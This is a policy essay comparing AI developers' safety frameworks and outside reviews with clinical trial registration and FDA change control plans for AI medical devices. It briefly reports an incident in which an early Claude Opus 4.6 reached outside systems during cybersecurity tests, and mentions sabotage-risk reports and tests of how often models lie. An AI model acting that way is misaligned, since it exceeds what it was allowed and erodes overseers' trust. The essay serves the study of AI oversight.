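Outside reviews have probably already changed some of what developers write. In March 2026 METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had revised the report in the meantime and planned to update the public text. The same thing happened in May with METR's review of an earlier report on automated research. Neither announcement says outright that METR's criticisms prompted the revisions.

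Preparing for an outside review has also helped a developer find a mistake. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had reached outside systems, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Having to hand over complete records led staff to find the gap before METR had examined anything, which fits the research that Homewood and colleagues cite on employees who expect an audit.

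No published review is known to have stopped or delayed a model, and the timing of reviews makes that unlikely. METR's November review covered models that Anthropic already had in mid-July, almost four months earlier. Neither METR nor any other outside evaluator is known to have a veto over a release. Reviewers who work inside the company could in principle object before a decision is made, but this would constrain a developer only if the protocol stated what happens when a reviewer disagrees, such as a board vote or a delay until the company publishes a reply.

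## How far the evidence from medicine applies to AI

Medical journals can reject papers and drug regulators can keep products off the market, whereas METR can criticise Anthropic's risk reports but can't block a model's release. Because of this and other differences between trials and AI development, the history of trial registration is only a partial guide to what AI developers would do.

### Promising to act as well as to measure

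About a third of clinical trials depart from their registered primary outcome, even though keeping to it means little worse for the team than a less exciting paper. An AI developer that has promised to delay a valuable product has a far stronger reason to depart from its plan, so developers would probably break such promises more often than trial teams do. The rate in medicine should be a better guide to promises that are easy to keep, such as publishing a test result within 30 days.

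Outsiders can sometimes spot a missing action more easily than a missing trial outcome. If a developer promises that an outside team will spend 100 hours attacking a model before release, anyone can compare the release date with the date of the team's report. A promise to halt training involves no such public event, so a breach is much harder to see. Overall, registering actions makes an AI protocol less binding, mainly because a developer has much more to lose by keeping its promises.

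### What outsiders can read

COMPare's researchers could check a trial's plan against the published paper, and the reports that California requires with each new AI model allow a similar check on releases. But developers decide how much to disclose about training and their own staff's use of a model, and some of their most important promises concern those activities. This is partly why outsiders couldn't be sure whether OpenAI had kept its promise to halt Astra's development.

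Many medical trials also never have their results published in a journal, but registry entries show that the trials began, so campaigners can tell whose results are missing. AI has no comparable public list of the models that companies have started to train. This secrecy makes AI protocols less binding than trial registrations, especially for companies' internal work.

### Who can refuse

The FDA's record fits the idea that companies take more care over reporting when they need a regulator's permission. Although the agency fined nobody, one study found that companies had posted every required result from trials behind newly approved drugs, compared with 64% for trials under the reporting law generally. The comparison is rough, because approved drugs mostly had good results to report.

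Most AI releases need nobody's permission. State AI laws let officials penalise a developer after a breach, which is closer to the FDA's unused fines than to its approval process. AI protocols are therefore much less binding than trial protocols, which limits what a registry could achieve by itself. Researchers rushed to register their trials in 2005 because leading journals would otherwise have rejected their papers, but a developer that ignored an AI registry could still release its models.

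### A dozen developers instead of thousands of trials

AI protocols are more binding than trial registrations because there are few enough of them for outsiders to check. Most researchers who run trials can safely assume that nobody will compare their paper with the registry, whereas a handful of watchdogs and journalists can read every AI company's safety framework. The Midas Project compared GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's framework within weeks of the model's release. A leading developer that silently departs from its plan runs a real risk of being noticed, at least if the departure leaves a public trace.

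There are so few AI developers that researchers will struggle to learn which checks work. Suppose a government randomly chose six of twelve developers for outside reviews, and five of those six then kept a particular promise, while one of the other six did. Even if the reviews made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The trial of reminder emails could detect a difference of ten percentage points because it included 379 clinical trials. Researchers could count promises instead of companies, but the same few executives decide whether a company keeps any of its promises, so each promise would add less evidence than a separate trial would.

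Reminders would probably have less effect on leading AI companies than they do in medicine, because these companies employ people to apply their frameworks and are unlikely to have forgotten them. A company that departs from its framework has more likely chosen to do so or interpreted the text in its own favour.

### Rules that go out of date

A measurement scheduled for day 15 of a trial means the same thing at the end of the trial as at the start. AI thresholds and tests become outdated faster. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity within about seven months under the same framework. Developers have more legitimate reasons than trial teams to amend their plans, but they can also more easily pass off a change made for convenience as a legitimate one.

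Rapid change therefore tends to make AI protocols less binding. Occasionally it makes them more binding, as when Astra triggered a promise that OpenAI had not yet rewritten.

### Medical devices that keep changing

The FDA has faced a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI. A maker may want to retrain its software whenever it collects more patient data, but it generally has to submit a new application for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission in advance. The plan lists the changes the maker intends to make, how it will test each one, and what results each must achieve. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.

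The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, a change consistent with an approved plan needs no new application. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't win approval for a poor device by promising to improve it later. The FDA may also insist that the plan include performance requirements and a duty to give notice if the device does not work as intended.

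The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test and the result needed to pass it. For each change, the maker should explain how it will manage its data, retrain the model, evaluate the new version and deliver the update to users. The maker should also assess the benefits and risks of the changes.

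One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient starts to deteriorate. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, and promises that the share of real emergencies it catches will not fall by more than a margin fixed in advance. If the retrained version passes, the maker can install it and record the change in its own files. If the new version can also predict an emergency before it begins, the maker needs a new application before it can sell the monitor for that purpose, because the plan did not cover prediction.

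A medical device maker has to follow the evaluation method in its plan as well as achieve the planned result. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the planned one. The maker needs a new application even though the plan covered the retraining. OpenAI, by contrast, did not need anyone's permission to add four scenarios to its set of simulated cyberattacks before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

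If a maker departs from its plan, its device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded". These are legal terms for a product that nobody may sell across state lines. The FDA can seize such products or ask a court to stop the sales. The guidance isn't binding, but these prohibitions come from statute. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, describes the same basic test and consequences in the August 2025 version of the guidance. A maker can decide against a planned change, or submit a new application instead, without breaching its plan.

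The table compares these plans with AI companies' safety frameworks.

| | AI safety framework | Device change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the plan | The developer | The FDA |
| How the author can loosen it | By its own internal procedure | Generally by a new application to the FDA |
| Reward for following it | Reputation, and compliance with some state laws | Updates without a new application |
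| Risk from a breach | Criticism, and fines under some state laws | Loss of the right to sell the device |
| Who first judges whether the plan's conditions are met | The developer | The maker, using tests the FDA has reviewed |

### An update to lung software

Fibresolve, an AI system that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a form of lung scarring, shows how a plan can work in practice. The FDA authorised its plan together with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, when the maker later updated the software, the new version had to reach the same targets as the original for the share of patients with the disease whom it correctly identified (sensitivity) and the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly ruled out (specificity).

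The plan also ruled out some easier ways to pass. The maker had to keep test patients separate from training patients, because a model can score well on cases it was trained on. The maker also had to check that the update was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. An AI developer could adopt both rules without waiting for a regulator.

We can't judge from one update how often makers follow their plans, and there is little wider evidence. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) found that little was known even about how often makers updated their authorised AI devices. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes and the required performance, with trade secrets removed. But a maker documents each change in its own quality records, so outsiders can't readily check the changes against the plan the way COMPare checked trial papers.

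The FDA may not look closely either. When a maker next applies to change the device, the agency wants a summary of the updates made under the plan, but it does not intend to reassess whether they were adequate. A maker could therefore record a failed test as a pass and might escape notice for years. The maker would risk more than a trial team that switches outcomes, because the agency can refuse to approve a high-risk device and must refuse if it finds that the maker's quality controls break the rules.

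### What the maker gains

Clinical researchers get little direct reward for following a registered plan, whereas device makers get to skip an application each time they make a planned change. In draft guidance covering devices more generally, the FDA suggested that this may let makers improve their products more quickly. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on the European Union's rules, gives some idea of the benefit by reporting that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead makers in Europe to stop changing their AI models once they are on sale.

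The timing of the reward matters as well as its size. A device maker gets its reward, an exemption from the ordinary application process, at the moment it follows the plan. If it wants to do something else, it has to apply as usual. This largely avoids the time inconsistency that weakens an AI developer's promise to pause.

Most makers have not taken up the offer. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, only 28 (about 17%) had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Some makers may not expect to change their devices much, and others may find it too hard to specify changes in advance. This suggests that even a useful exemption may attract only a minority of developers if filing a plan is optional.

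The exemption has value only because device makers otherwise need permission. A government could offer AI developers a similar bargain, letting a release go ahead at once if it met an agreed plan and making any other release wait for a review. The government would first have to require reviews, because a voluntary registry imposes no delay that it could waive.

### Specifying a general-purpose model

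The lung software has one job, and its maker can test it on patients whose diagnosis is known. A general-purpose model has too many uses for any developer to list them all and set a passing score for each. The paper on Europe's reform raises a similar objection even for medical devices, because a plan covers only the changes a maker can foresee when it applies, and makers of innovative AI often can't foresee what they will change.

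Unexpected abilities are more serious in general-purpose models than in devices like the intensive care monitor. In the FDA's example, the monitor's maker could sell the new version for its original purpose and apply for permission to advertise its unexpected ability to predict emergencies. If a general-purpose model unexpectedly learns to break into computer networks, it is dangerous whether or not its developer advertises the ability.

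The FDA is still deciding how to regulate medical devices built on generative AI, and it published a discussion paper on them in August 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such devices accept open-ended requests, give variable answers and can perform many tasks. Their makers also often build on another company's model, which that company may change. The agency lists change control plans as one possible way to manage updates, but it holds the device maker responsible for testing the finished product, not the underlying model.

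The FDA's discussion paper raises the idea of testing generative AI medical devices somewhat as medical boards test doctors, by examining a range of skills and then monitoring performance in practice. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's commentary, quotes the FDA as considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release. That could be reasonable for a device whose maker can quickly restore the previous version. It is much riskier for a model that could help someone build a weapon, or whose weights a thief could copy, because the developer could not undo the harm by withdrawing the model.

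These questions may stay open for some time. RAPS's *GenAI* reported that the FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

The objection is weaker against a protocol that covers only a few dangers, because a developer can register one test, a cut-off and a response for its next release without predicting everything the model will do. xAI's limit on how often its models could lie in the MASK test was as precise as a target for a medical device. Knowing what limit would be safe is harder. The maker of diagnostic software can compare the software's answers with patients' confirmed illnesses, but AI developers have no comparable way to check how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon.
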